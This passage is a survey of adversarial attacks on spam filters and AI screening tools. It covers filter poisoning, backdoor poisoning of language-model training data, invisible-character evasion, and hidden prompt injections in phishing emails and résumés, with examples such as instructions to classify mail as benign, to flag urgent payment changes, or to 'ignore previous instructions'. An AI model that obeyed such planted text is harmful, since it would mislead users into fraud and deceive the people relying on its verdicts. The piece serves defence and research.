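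Restricting the spammer to one added word keeps the computation manageable. If the spammer could add or remove any of the 54 words, each email would have 2⁵⁴ possible versions, and the filter would have to consider all of them as possible originals. Naveiro and colleagues suggest sampling the originals to save time, and they also tried the method with two added words.

Another assumption is that nobody has tampered with the training mail, so its spam shows what spammers would write if there were no filter. But by 2004, any collection of recent spam already contained padded messages. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, suggest using the oldest available spam, for instance from the mid-1990s, as the undisguised version. However, spam also changes through ordinary drift, so not every difference between old and new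 spam is a disguise.

### Who moves first

Later models are what economists call Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first, anticipating how a follower who sees the move will respond. In some models the operator leads and the spammer responds to the filter actually in use, while in others the spammer leads and the operator responds to the spammer's actual disguise.

In Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' model, the spammer moves first by choosing how to alter messages, and the operator then retrains the filter in response. Their example is a program that sends spam from hijacked computers, and a detector that raises an alarm when a computer sends too many emails in a day. The spammer sends fewer emails to stay under the limit, and the operator responds by lowering it. Eventually, a lower limit would flag too many innocent computers, and sending fewer emails would earn the spammer too little.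 Neither side then gains by changing anything, a state game theorists call an equilibrium. Before deploying the detector, the operator can calculate its error rate at equilibrium and decide whether that rate is acceptable.

The equilibrium depends largely on how much altering a feature reduces the sender's profit. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, a shorter version of this work, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton simulated items with six numerical features. A bad item that got through unaltered earned its sender 1. If the sender altered nothing, the average profit per bad item was 0.19. At the equilibrium, it was 0.50 when alterations didn't reduce the profit, but only 0.20 when they reduced it even moderately. When blocking a good item was penalized ten times as heavily as missing a bad one, the sender earned 0.61 without altering anything, because the classifier let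 most items through.

An operator should therefore prefer features that are hard to fake, even if other features do better on old data. The same paper notes that words are easy to change, and credits a fall in spam's share of email in 2005 to checks on senders' network addresses and to blocking mail sent directly from home computers. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also apply the model to online loan applications, where asking for proof of home ownership makes it harder to lie about owning one.

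Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, object that if the spammer moves first, the operator learns how future spam will differ before choosing a filter. In their model the operator moves first, and the sender sees the filter before changing any mail. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues' order, with the spammer first, describes retraining reasonably well, while Brückner and Scheffer's suits the choice of a filter that has to last for some time. Assuming that the sender knows everything about the filter is pessimistic, though, since email providers do not publish theirs.

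Brückner and Scheffer's sender wants a low score but pays for the squared size of each change, multiplied by a price. In the simplest version, the sender's best response lowers the score of every message by

(sum of the squared weights) / price

Suppose the filter has only ten features, the four words of the invented email and the six innocent words. Their squared weights add up to 9. At a price of 3, the sender can lower the email's score by 3.0, to exactly 0, and it passes. If all the weights are halved, every verdict stays the same before any manipulation, and the email scores 1.5. But the squared weights now add up to 2.25, so the sender can lower the score by just 0.75, and the filter still flags the email. Larger weights let the sender lower the score by more, which fits Lowd and Meek's finding that smaller weights made maxent harder to beat.

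In this example, the sender's best response to the original weights includes deleting two thirds of the word "refinance". The mathematics requires features that can take any value, whereas a word is either in a message or not. Li and Vorobeychik criticise this restriction and offer a method for features that are either present or absent. They also propose a faster alternative, in which the operator generates disguised spam that beats the current filter, adds it to the training mail, retrains and repeats. Unlike with ordinary retraining, the operator does not have to wait for spammers to send the disguised messages. In their experiments, this alternative did nearly as well as the exact method.

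### Tests on later mail

Brückner and Scheffer trained filters on samples of 400 old messages from each of four collections and tested them on later mail. On three collections, the game-based filters generally beat the ordinary ones. On the fourth, which covered only about three months, the results differed little. Their best version did significantly better than logistic regression on 57 batches of later mail and significantly worse on 5. It also beat a filter designed for a sender who wants to do as much damage as possible, by 48 batches to 9. Spammers want profit, so that filter guards against attacks that would be unprofitable.

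The order of moves mattered much less. Brückner and Scheffer's best version won only 16 batches to 14 against an earlier model in which both sides choose at the same time. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) developed that approach further. The advantage over ordinary filters also shrank as the training sample grew. The spammers who wrote the later mail had never encountered any of these filters. The tests show that the filters coped better with several years of changes in mail, which include ordinary drift as well as reactions to other filters.

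In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues drop the assumption that the spammer has a single best response. When several responses are equally good for the spammer, they design their filter for the one that is worst for the operator. They trained it on the 2,000 oldest messages in a collection spanning 1993 to 2007. It generally did worse than plain logistic regression on mail up to 2001, because it was designed for changes that had not yet happened, but it did better on later mail.

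From 2003 on, their filter also beat Brückner and Scheffer's every year with at least one setting for how much artificial spam to add during training, but an operator would have to choose that setting in advance. Adding 5% or 7.5% as much artificial spam as there was real spam gave the best results, and 25% was usually the worst choice. The results also depended heavily on the calculation's starting values. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (2025) extends this family of models and uses four email collections, including the Ling-Spam messages from 2004.

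### Choosing between filters at random

Dritsoula and colleagues let both sides adapt fully and found that the operator has to choose the rule at random. If the threshold is fixed and all the attackers stay just below it, the operator gains by lowering it slightly, and the attackers move again. The alternation in Dalvi and colleagues' longer game has a similar cause, since each side was responding to a fixed choice by the other. Switching randomly between several thresholds leaves attackers no fixed threshold to stay below. Their best response is then to imitate only the kinds of normal behaviour that bring them the most profit.

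*Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings* (Vorobeychik and Li, 2014) finds that the value of switching between two filters depends on the kind of attack. The operator should use each filter half the time against targeted attacks, even if one is more accurate. Against indiscriminate attacks, which include most spam, always using the more accurate filter is usually best. Switching confuses an attacker only to the extent that the filters disagree. In the paper's experiments on email, the benefit faded as both filters learned from more messages and became more alike.

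## Corrupting a filter through its training mail

Retraining was the only effective defence that Lowd and Meek found against added words, but if a filter learns from the mail that arrives, anyone who can send mail can contribute to its training. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker could poison the training of SpamBayes, one of the two filters that Wittel and Wu had tested, to make it block legitimate mail.

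In this scenario, an organisation filters all its users' mail with SpamBayes and retrains the filter periodically, perhaps every week, on all the mail it has received. The attacker chooses the text of the attack messages but has little control over their headers. The organisation always labels these messages correctly as spam, but training on the ordinary words in them harms the filter.

### How ordinary words come to look suspicious

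SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

score of a word = share of spam containing it / (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A score of 0.5 means the word is equally common in spam and legitimate mail, which corresponds to a naive Bayes weight of zero. If the filter has seen a word in only a few messages, it moves that word's score toward a preset value. The example below leaves out this adjustment.

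Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and three words are each ten times as common in the legitimate mail as in the spam. An attacker then sends 101 messages containing all three words, and the filter trains on them as spam.

| Word | Legitimate messages with the word | Spam with the word, before and after | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
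| report | 1,000 | 100 → 201 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| agenda | 100 | 10 → 111 | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| turbine | 10 | 1 → 102 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

The score of "report" hardly changes, because the word had already appeared in so many legitimate messages. "Turbine" changes from evidence of legitimate mail to strong evidence of spam. "Agenda" stops counting, because its score now falls between 0.4 and 0.6, and SpamBayes ignores words in that range.

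SpamBayes combines the scores of up to 150 words in a message, those furthest from 0.5, into a message score that also runs from 0 to 1. It treats the message as legitimate if this score is at most 0.15, as spam if it is above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. Nelson and colleagues consider an "unsure" label on a legitimate message nearly as bad as a spam label, because a user who has to check a long list of doubtful messages gains little from the filter.

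### Sending the whole dictionary

Adding a word to an attack message raises that word's score without changing the scores of the other words in the message, and a higher word score never makes a message look more legitimate. So the attacker loses nothing by adding more words. The ideal attack message would contain every word that might occur in the victim's legitimate mail.

Nelson and colleagues approximated this with an English dictionary of 98,568 words and the 90,000 most common words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an early online discussion system. They tested both on a public collection based on the energy company Enron's mail, using 10,000 training messages, half of them spam. The Usenet list did more damage because it included slang and common misspellings. Using that list, 101 attack messages, 1% of the training set, made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers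 concluded that most users would then gain nothing from keeping the filter on.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack. With 204 attack messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. With 101 messages, the ratios would be about half as large. Each attack message is as long as a novel, so a simple limit on length would stop it. Nelson and colleagues pointed out the imbalance and thought an attacker could adapt to checks on length or vocabulary, but they did not test this.

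Shorter lists can also do some harm. Graham-Cumming describes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. The share of flagged messages that were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. In the first test, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate therefore roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%.

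### Blocking one particular email

An attacker who wants to stop a single email needs far fewer words. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing competing bids. The contractor sends the customer spam that mentions the rival companies, their products and their employees. When the customer's filter trains on these messages, it learns to associate those names with spam and may send the real bids to the spam folder. Bids often follow a common template, which would make their words easier to guess.

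To test this, the researchers picked 20 legitimate emails at random as targets and used a training set of 5,000 messages. They sent 300 attack messages (6% of 5,000, though the paper gives 16%). When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in a target, the filter reclassified 60% of the targets as "unsure" or spam. With 100 attack messages and half of the words guessed, it misclassified 32% of the targets. Partial guesses are enough because the scores of the guessed words rise a lot, while those of the other words fall only slightly.

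Jonker, Mauw and Schmitz applied the idea to elections in *Reverse Bayesian poisoning*. The online voting system Helios emails voters their login details, and a voter who never sees that email cannot vote. Helios takes no further action if someone fails to vote. The researchers mixed words from Helios's standard emails with words typical of spam, and trained the filter Bogofilter on the resulting messages. In some cases, fewer than 50 of these messages gave a genuine election email a spam probability above 99%, Bogofilter's threshold for blocking it. Each attack message had 115 words, about the length of a real Helios email, so the objection about novel-length messages does not apply.

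The experiment used one filter on a laptop and four fictional elections. It assumed that the victim would mark every attack message as spam and that voters would not look for a missing invitation. The researchers avoided trying the attack on Gmail. Gmail users share a filter and real organisations use Helios, so even a crude test might have taught Gmail to block genuine election mail.

### Two defences and their limits

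Nelson and colleagues' first idea was to test each message before letting the filter learn from it. They trained a small filter on 20 messages, trained another on the same 20 plus the message in question, and compared how well the two classified 50 other messages. They repeated this with five different samples and rejected the message if it worsened classification too much on average.

Each dictionary-style message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate emails by at least 6.8 on average, while none of the 120 ordinary spam messages reduced it by more than 4.4. A cutoff between the two figures therefore caught every attack message and rejected no ordinary spam. Attack messages with fewer words might each do less damage and fall below the cutoff, but the researchers left larger tests for later.

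This defence failed against the targeted attack. The contractor's spam harms only the competing bids, which have not arrived yet, so the filter still does well on the 50 test messages.

The other defence was to move the thresholds. Poisoning raises the scores of both spam and legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when SpamBayes's usual thresholds no longer separate the two. Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on half of the mail and used its scores on the other half to choose new thresholds. With these, the filter never labelled legitimate messages as spam and labelled only a moderate number of them "unsure". But it labelled almost all spam "unsure" even when attack messages made up just 1% of the training set, so the user would have to sort out the spam by hand.

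### Poisoning outside the laboratory

It is harder to establish whether spammers ever did this deliberately. Graham-Cumming noticed in 2006 that companies' opinions about poisoning matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark, which sold other kinds of filters, warned that innocent words could fool statistical filters. Postini added that users who corrected the resulting mistakes would teach their filters to distrust those words. Process Software, which sold a statistical filter, replied that such tricks were still very common but had little or no effect.

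Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real but "either impractical or defeatable". He had also poisoned a filter by sending spam containing a single made-up word, different each time. This increases the total amount of spam in the training mail, so each genuine spam word occurs in a smaller share of it and looks less suspicious. It took 341,700 of these messages to get 101 of his 3,417 real spam messages past the filter, and deleting rare words from the filter's records would have defeated the attack.

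Spammers may pad a message with ordinary words to get past the current filter or to corrupt the next version. The message looks the same either way, and if the recipient marks it as spam, the filter learns from those words in both cases. Evasion is the more likely motive for most spammers, because they gain little directly when a filter blocks a stranger's legitimate mail.

Deliberate poisoning through false reports is much better documented. Webmail services let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these reports to improve their filters. A spammer who reports their own spam as "not spam" can only be trying to influence the filter. *Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of reports at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to do this. The false reports let spammers keep sending from the same network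 addresses for longer. The paper's detection method identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%.

Spammers have also tried to poison Gmail's filter. Elie Bursztein of Google wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts to mislead the filter this way between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein did not report how much spam got through as a result, so we can't tell from his account whether the attempts succeeded.

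These attacks aim to get spam into the inbox, which is the opposite of what Nelson and colleagues' attacks were meant to do. In the 2008 experiments, the attack messages were always correctly labelled as spam, and the researchers suggested that an attacker who could get messages labelled as legitimate would be more powerful. A "not spam" button gives attackers that ability. False reports can also hurt competitors, as in the bidding example, and Bursztein shows a black-market post on how to "use Google" to take out a rival.

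If a system learns from its users' reports, adversaries can influence what it learns by becoming users or taking over users' accounts. A mail provider cannot easily do without the reports, because recipients know best which messages they wanted. The provider may also use the reports to measure how well the filter works. The classifications of a filter trained on false reports will tend to match those reports, so its measured error rate can look low while more spam reaches the inbox.

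### Deciding whose reports to trust

Bursztein recommends limiting how much of the training data can come from any small group of users or network addresses. He also advises comparing each new version of a filter with the old one on the same mail, and keeping a fixed set of carefully chosen messages that every new version must classify correctly before it goes into use. Recent false reports cannot alter the labels in that set. But like Nelson and colleagues' test, the set is unlikely to reveal damage to how the filter classifies kinds of messages it does not contain.

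Another option is to give more weight to people whose past reports have been reliable. In the system that Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor (2009), in *Trusting Spam Reporters*, designed, each user has a trust level. The system groups nearly identical messages into a campaign and adds up the trust levels of the trusted users who reported it:

spam score of a campaign = the sum of the trust levels of all trusted users who reported it

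If the total is high enough, the system blocks the campaign. Users gain trust by agreeing with other trusted users, and by doing so early. The system rewards each user at most once per time period, so nobody can build a high trust level quickly.

An attacker could still earn trust by behaving well for a while and exploit it later. When Zheleva and colleagues simulated malicious users, the damage stayed within reasonable limits unless the attacker controlled most of the provider's accounts. Their tests on real reports did not include anyone trying to cheat the system. Hijacked accounts might be a harder problem than the simulations suggest, because a spammer who takes over a reliable user's account would also gain that user's trust level.

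### From spam filters to language models

Large language models learn from text collected from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison them by publishing documents there. One kind of poisoning creates a backdoor. The model behaves normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then does something the attacker chose.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training text. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), giving the larger models proportionally more text. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest model,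 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model.

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a general model into an assistant. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. A larger training set therefore gives little protection against such attacks, and it gives attackers more places to publish poisoned examples.

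Later work shows that the percentage of poisoned examples does matter for some kinds of poisoning. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied an attack that makes a model favour a chosen subject, such as Catholicism, without needing a trigger. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 training examples worked as well as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000, which is also 40%. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found that poisoned models became worse at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share grew.

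The difference may depend on whether clean data contradicts the poison. SpamBayes's formula shows a similar contrast, although language models do not work by counting words. With 100 times as much ordinary mail in the example above, the same 101 attack messages would raise the score of "turbine" only from 0.09 to 0.17, because the filter would have seen the word in many more legitimate messages. But a made-up word found only in the attack messages would score close to 1 however much other mail there was. A rare trigger is like the made-up word, since ordinary text contains no examples of how a model should respond to it.

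Souly and colleagues tested simple behaviours, and did not test whether the backdoors would survive the full training that companies give a model before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer runs a command the attacker chose. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text and then trained the models on clean data in several further stages.

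The backdoor survived, and it was stronger in larger models. When the trigger was a kind of text that could occur in ordinary requests, the model with 4 billion parameters ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, compared with 13.1% for the model with 0.6 billion. When the trigger was a rare string, the figure for the largest model was only 10.5%.

But 0.1% of the text amounted to about 500,000 documents. In a single run with 2,500 documents, ten times the number in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the rare trigger worked on 1.4% of requests. So a few hundred documents may be enough to create a simple backdoor in a model that has had only its initial training, but there is no evidence yet that so few can make a finished model carry out harmful actions reliably.

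The poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary ability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor. Nelson and colleagues' test for harmful training messages missed the targeted attack for a similar reason. Since nobody can guarantee that web text is clean, Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check a model's actions before it takes them, for example by requiring a person to approve risky commands.

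## Mail filters in 2026: invisible characters and hidden text

The spam filters in the experiments so far judged messages mainly by their words, but large providers use much more evidence. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists the network address a message comes from, the sender's domain (the part of an email address after the @), whether bulk senders have authenticated their mail, and what users report. Words still matter, and Google's *Learn how Gmail blocks your messages* explains that Gmail might block an email because it contains words that look like spam or because its sender has a history of sending spam.

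Authentication means checking that a message comes from the domain it names. Google's *Gmail spam and authentication*, updated in June 2026, names three standards. SPF lets a domain's owner list the servers that may send its mail, DKIM adds a cryptographic signature, and DMARC ties these checks to the sender address the recipient sees. Messages that fail these checks may go to Gmail's spam folder.

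Microsoft divides Defender for Office 365, its product for organisations, into four layers. Edge protection handles incoming mail first, sender intelligence checks who sent it, and content filtering checks the message itself. The last layer can remove spam, phishing and malware from mailboxes after delivery. Some email security products, including one from Sublime Security, also use a language model to analyse messages.

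Much of this work now concerns phishing, fraudulent mail meant to get passwords or money from the recipient. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports about 7.6 billion email phishing threats from April to June, or roughly 84 million a day.

### Splitting words with invisible characters

Most emails consist of code that a mail program turns into the text on the screen. A filter that reads the code may therefore process different text from what the recipient sees.

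Microsoft's *ASCII smuggling* (2026), published in September, describes a phishing campaign that exploited this gap with emails offering businesses loans and credit lines. The sender put an invisible character inside words such as "funding". Recipients still saw "funding", but a filter searching for that word would find only "fun" and "ding". Filters that use neural networks can have the same problem, because they split text into familiar pieces before analysing it, and the extra character changes the pieces.

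If the filter has no weights for the fragments, splitting "refinance" and "free" in the invented email would lower its score to −0.5, just as deleting them would, but the recipient could still read both words.

Microsoft's researchers found the campaign while looking for prompt injection, which is text placed in material a language model reads in order to steer the model's output. Their rule searched for invisible characters, which can spell out whole instructions that a model can read without a person seeing them. The first version raised false alarms over the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, which use the same characters. After the researchers excluded those, most of the remaining matches were harmless, such as messages from security researchers testing the technique.

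On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and the number peaked at 2.37 million on February 26. About 96% of the matches came from one group of finance-themed domains. Microsoft counted 148 of these domains on the first day, with names that recombined a few words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The messages the researchers examined contained split words but no hidden instructions.

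The campaign ran almost entirely on weekdays. By late March its weekday volume had fallen by about 80%, and after May 15 the invisible characters largely disappeared. The wider campaign had started months earlier without them and continued after the sender dropped them.

Microsoft's main remedy is to remove invisible characters before analysing the text, which would restore the invented email's score to 3.0. Its filter can also take a picture of the message and extract the words from it, so that it analyses the text the recipient sees. A third option is to treat the characters as evidence of spam, because they rarely occur in legitimate mail except in the three flags. Graham's filter learned to treat "V1agra" as evidence of spam for the same reason.

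The trick seems to have made little difference to Microsoft's customers. More than 99% of the messages triggered layers of the filter that did not depend on spotting the characters, such as checks on the sender's reputation and on links. Microsoft does not say whether any of the rest reached an inbox. On the busiest day, 1% would have been about 24,000 messages. Senders used the trick for three months, but that does not show that it worked against other filters, because inserting a character takes almost no effort and they had little reason to stop even if it achieved nothing.

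### Hidden newsletters and stories

Senders can also hide whole paragraphs, for example by making the type too small to see. This is the good word attack without its main drawback, because the recipient no longer sees the innocent words. The network security company Cisco monitored the practice from March 2024 to July 2025, and Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* reports that it was growing.

Barracuda, which sells email security, found hidden text in more than a million phishing emails between April and July 2026. The visible text promised gift cards or warned that reward points were about to expire. The hidden text contained stories, small talk or project notes, with words such as "puppy" and "book" to outweigh "rewards" and "card". Barracuda's *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (2026) adds that the senders used several methods of hiding the text at once, in case a filter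 or mail program defeated one of them. Generative AI can write different filler for every message, which makes it harder for a filter to recognise the text from earlier spam. Lowd and Meek had expected senders to use language models this way.

In May 2026, Bertiger and Wescott of Sublime Security described similar messages in *Prompt injection attacks don't look like what you're seeing in social media*. One was a fake renewal notice for cloud storage that contained the small print of a real Adidas newsletter. The sender presumably chose the newsletter because filters had let it through before. Another message, about health insurance, contained a scene from a romance novel in nearly the same colour as the background. Sublime's product caught both. Its language model generated a note that the insurance email used irrelevant stories to evade spam filters.

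Wescott told the news site IT Brew, "We did not see it work", though he could imagine a situation where it would. He had seen a few dozen different cases in the week of the interview.

Bertiger and Wescott call this prompt injection, although neither hidden text contains instructions for a model. The newsletter is misleading evidence about what kind of message the email is, much like the innocent words that senders added to spam in 2004. An instruction exploits a language model's tendency to follow commands in the text it reads, a tendency that naive Bayes lacks. The difference matters when companies count attacks. Bertiger and Wescott say that fewer than 1% of the prompt injections they see resemble the ones in the headlines, such as "ignore previous instructions".

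A few senders have tried giving direct instructions to AI filters. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes a fake Booking.com invoice from September 2025 whose hidden text told any language model reading it to classify the email as benign. *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (Scholten and Filar, 2026) reports a campaign whose hidden text imitated an AI system's reasoning. Sublime's product flagged those emails too.

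Hidden text can also target the recipient's own AI assistant. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a phishing campaign, based on an analysis Barracuda published in October. The emails looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped them pass sender-reputation checks. Each contained a password-protected attachment, which ordinary email security has trouble inspecting, and gave the recipient the password. If the recipient ignored the email, a hidden instruction could still make an inbox-summarising assistant present it as legitimate or urgent.

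Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was. It also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add an urgent task to change a supplier's payment details. A person who relies on the summary may never look at the original, and would not see the hidden text there anyway. Barracuda recommends removing hidden text before an AI system reads a message and requiring a person to approve payments.

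### When language models write the mail

Language models can now do the rewriting that Graham thought in 2003 would be too much work for most spammers. *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which spam detection accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT, and another in which phishing emails written by ChatGPT, Claude and Bard evaded detection in more than 70% of test cases. Emails that researchers generate for a test have no real sender, though, so these figures are weak evidence about filters that also consider a sender's record.

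Ordinary drift can also make a filter worse on new mail. Kulal and colleagues trained filters on 24,000 phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and 96,000 legitimate Enron emails from 1997 to mid-2001. They tested the filters on other mail from the same periods and on newer mail, which consisted of 4,491 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 and 22,458 slightly later Enron emails. The table shows the results for the best filter, a neural network. The F1 score combines the first two rows, and the share of legitimate mail flagged was calculated from the paper's numbers.

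| | Mail from the training periods | Later mail |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing caught | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Flagged messages that were phishing | 99.6% | 77.2% |
| Legitimate mail flagged | 0.1% | 5.5% |
| F1 score | 99.5% | 84.4% |

The filter missed more phishing, but the larger problem was false positives, which rose to 5.5% of legitimate mail. Yet that mail wasn't written to fool a filter, and it came from the same company as the training mail, Enron, and was only a little newer. Researchers would have to compare a language model's phishing with recent phishing written by people to learn whether it is unusually hard to catch, because a filter trained on old mail may do badly on both. Kulal and colleagues also tested their filters on phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama, and judged the filters resilient.

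These filters corrected misspellings and separated words that had been run together, to undo the distortions that phishers use. The paper states that this consistently improved the results, but in its tables for the later mail, the best filter without these corrections had an F1 score of 86.6%, slightly higher than the best filter with them.

### What the counts leave out

The companies' reports are good evidence that senders are trying these methods, and some show on what scale. Microsoft's figures are the most informative, because its rule counted every message with the invisible characters, regardless of how the rest of the filter classified it. But the researchers were counting those characters only because they had become well known in AI security. If the sender had used a trick that nobody was looking for, the researchers would not have seen a sudden jump.

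Barracuda's figure of a million emails includes only those it detected, and the number it missed is unknown. Similarly, Wescott said he had not seen the tactic work, but Sublime might never have known if a hidden story had fooled its filter and the recipient had not reported the email.

Success rates have this problem too. Kumaran writes that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but to calculate that figure Google has to estimate how much it misses. A filter with a very high success rate can still let through a lot of harmful mail. If the 7.6 billion threats that Microsoft detected in three months were 99.9% of the total, about 7.6 million others got through.

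A provider could estimate how much its filter misses by checking a random sample of delivered mail by hand, or by searching old mail for a trick it has just discovered. Microsoft, Barracuda and Sublime give no such estimate in their accounts of these campaigns. All three sell email security, and each account describes a growing threat and a product that stops it.

### Why providers still cope

Large providers get feedback quickly. When one recipient marks a message as spam, Gmail can use the report to catch similar messages sent to other people, and Microsoft can remove copies it has already delivered. Providers therefore have plenty of time to react to a campaign that lasts three months.

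Some campaigns end much sooner. On June 1, 2026, according to Microsoft, one sender reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. That is fewer than two recipients per organisation on average, so few colleagues could warn one another. The emails asked for a reply and had no links or malicious attachments for a filter to check. They also contained tracking images that showed the sender who had opened them, as in Graham-Cumming's 2004 experiment.

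Providers also rely on evidence that is harder to change than words, as Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues recommended. A sender can add an invisible character for free, but a new domain costs money and has no record of sending wanted mail.

Senders can get around some of these checks by sending through a service with a good reputation. The loan emails went out through ActiveCampaign, a legitimate marketing service, and about 92% of them came from one block of network addresses that is also used for ordinary newsletters. Blocking those addresses would have blocked the newsletters too. ActiveCampaign told Microsoft that invisible characters do not change its moderation system's verdicts and that heavy use of them counts as suspicious, but the loan emails went out through its service for months.

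Dishonest senders can also pass authentication. The June 1 emails passed SPF and DKIM because they were sent through Amazon's email service from a domain with DKIM configured.

Disguising every sign of spam at once is harder than disguising one. Microsoft could recognise the loan emails by the combination of their invisible characters, domain names, tracking links and sending addresses. When the sender stopped using the characters, the other signs remained. An attack that beats a text-only filter in an experiment may therefore fail against a provider that also checks the sender and the links, unless the sender can easily change those too.

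Some of the most effective measures against phishing are outside the mail filter. In March 2026 Microsoft disrupted the computer systems behind Tycoon2FA, a service that sells phishing tools to other criminals. Phishing linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million messages a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026, and no other service replaced it on a comparable scale.

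Finally, most of a spam filter's mistakes do little harm. An advertisement in the inbox wastes a few seconds, and a legitimate message in the spam folder is usually still there when someone looks for it. A provider can therefore tolerate many small errors and learn from them. Phishing is an exception, because a single reply can be expensive. Some of the June 1 emails impersonated a company's chief executive and asked for the executive's salary to go to a new bank account. A payroll clerk who believed one of them could send the money before anyone reported the message.

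## Hidden text in job applications and other documents judged by AI

Job applicants hide text for much the same reason as spammers. A résumé usually arrives as a PDF, and screening software extracts the text before it scores the applicant. The extracted text includes any white type on a white page, which a recruiter cannot see. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025), a syndicated New York Times story, describes a British recruiter who turned all the type in a résumé black and found a command at the bottom for ChatGPT to ignore its instructions and call the applicant exceptionally well qualified. The 23-year-old applicant, who had got the idea from TikTok, was not hired.

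Unlike a spammer, an applicant who hides text may deserve to get through, since a hidden list of skills can be true.

### Counting hidden text in real résumés

The largest count so far comes from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They searched 196,682 real résumés from the recruiting software company hireEZ. Between July 2024 and November 2025, 83,277 of these passed through a system that matches candidates to jobs. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems, which store and sort applications, and dated from July 2019 to December 2025.

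The researchers built two detectors. The first looks for type smaller than 4 points, type in nearly the same colour as the background, and text that leaves almost no mark on the page. A language model then classifies each suspicious passage as deliberately hidden or accidental, such as part of a watermark. In the second detector, a model compares a picture of every page with the extracted text and identifies words missing from the picture. The researchers ran both detectors on 62,029 résumés and checked samples by hand.

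| Flagged by | Résumés | Checked by hand | Deliberately hidden text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second only | 85 | 85 | 41 |
| Neither | 61,151 | 100 | 0 |

These checks imply that about 86% of the first detector's flags were correct, and 93% of the second's. The researchers used the first for the full count because running it on all the résumés cost about $20, compared with $2,680 for the second. It flagged 2,030 résumés, or 1.19% of the matching system's résumés and 0.91% of the others.

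Zhang and colleagues call this 1% a lower bound because the detector can miss hidden text. But about one flag in seven was wrong, which lowers the estimate slightly. The hand check of unflagged résumés was too small to show how many the detector missed. If 3% of unflagged résumés contained hidden text, a sample of 100 would include none of these about one time in twenty. The true share could therefore be anywhere from just under 1% to about 4%.

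In the tracking systems, the share of résumés with hidden text stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024, and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. In the matching system, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%. In *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a Duke University news release about the study, Kingery (2026) says the practice is accelerating quickly and reports that numbers rose sevenfold between July 2024 and November 2025. The number could rise while the share fell because the matching system was handling far more résumés by the end. Employers have more hidden text to deal with, but a given applicant is no more likely to use it than in 2024.

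### Mostly keywords

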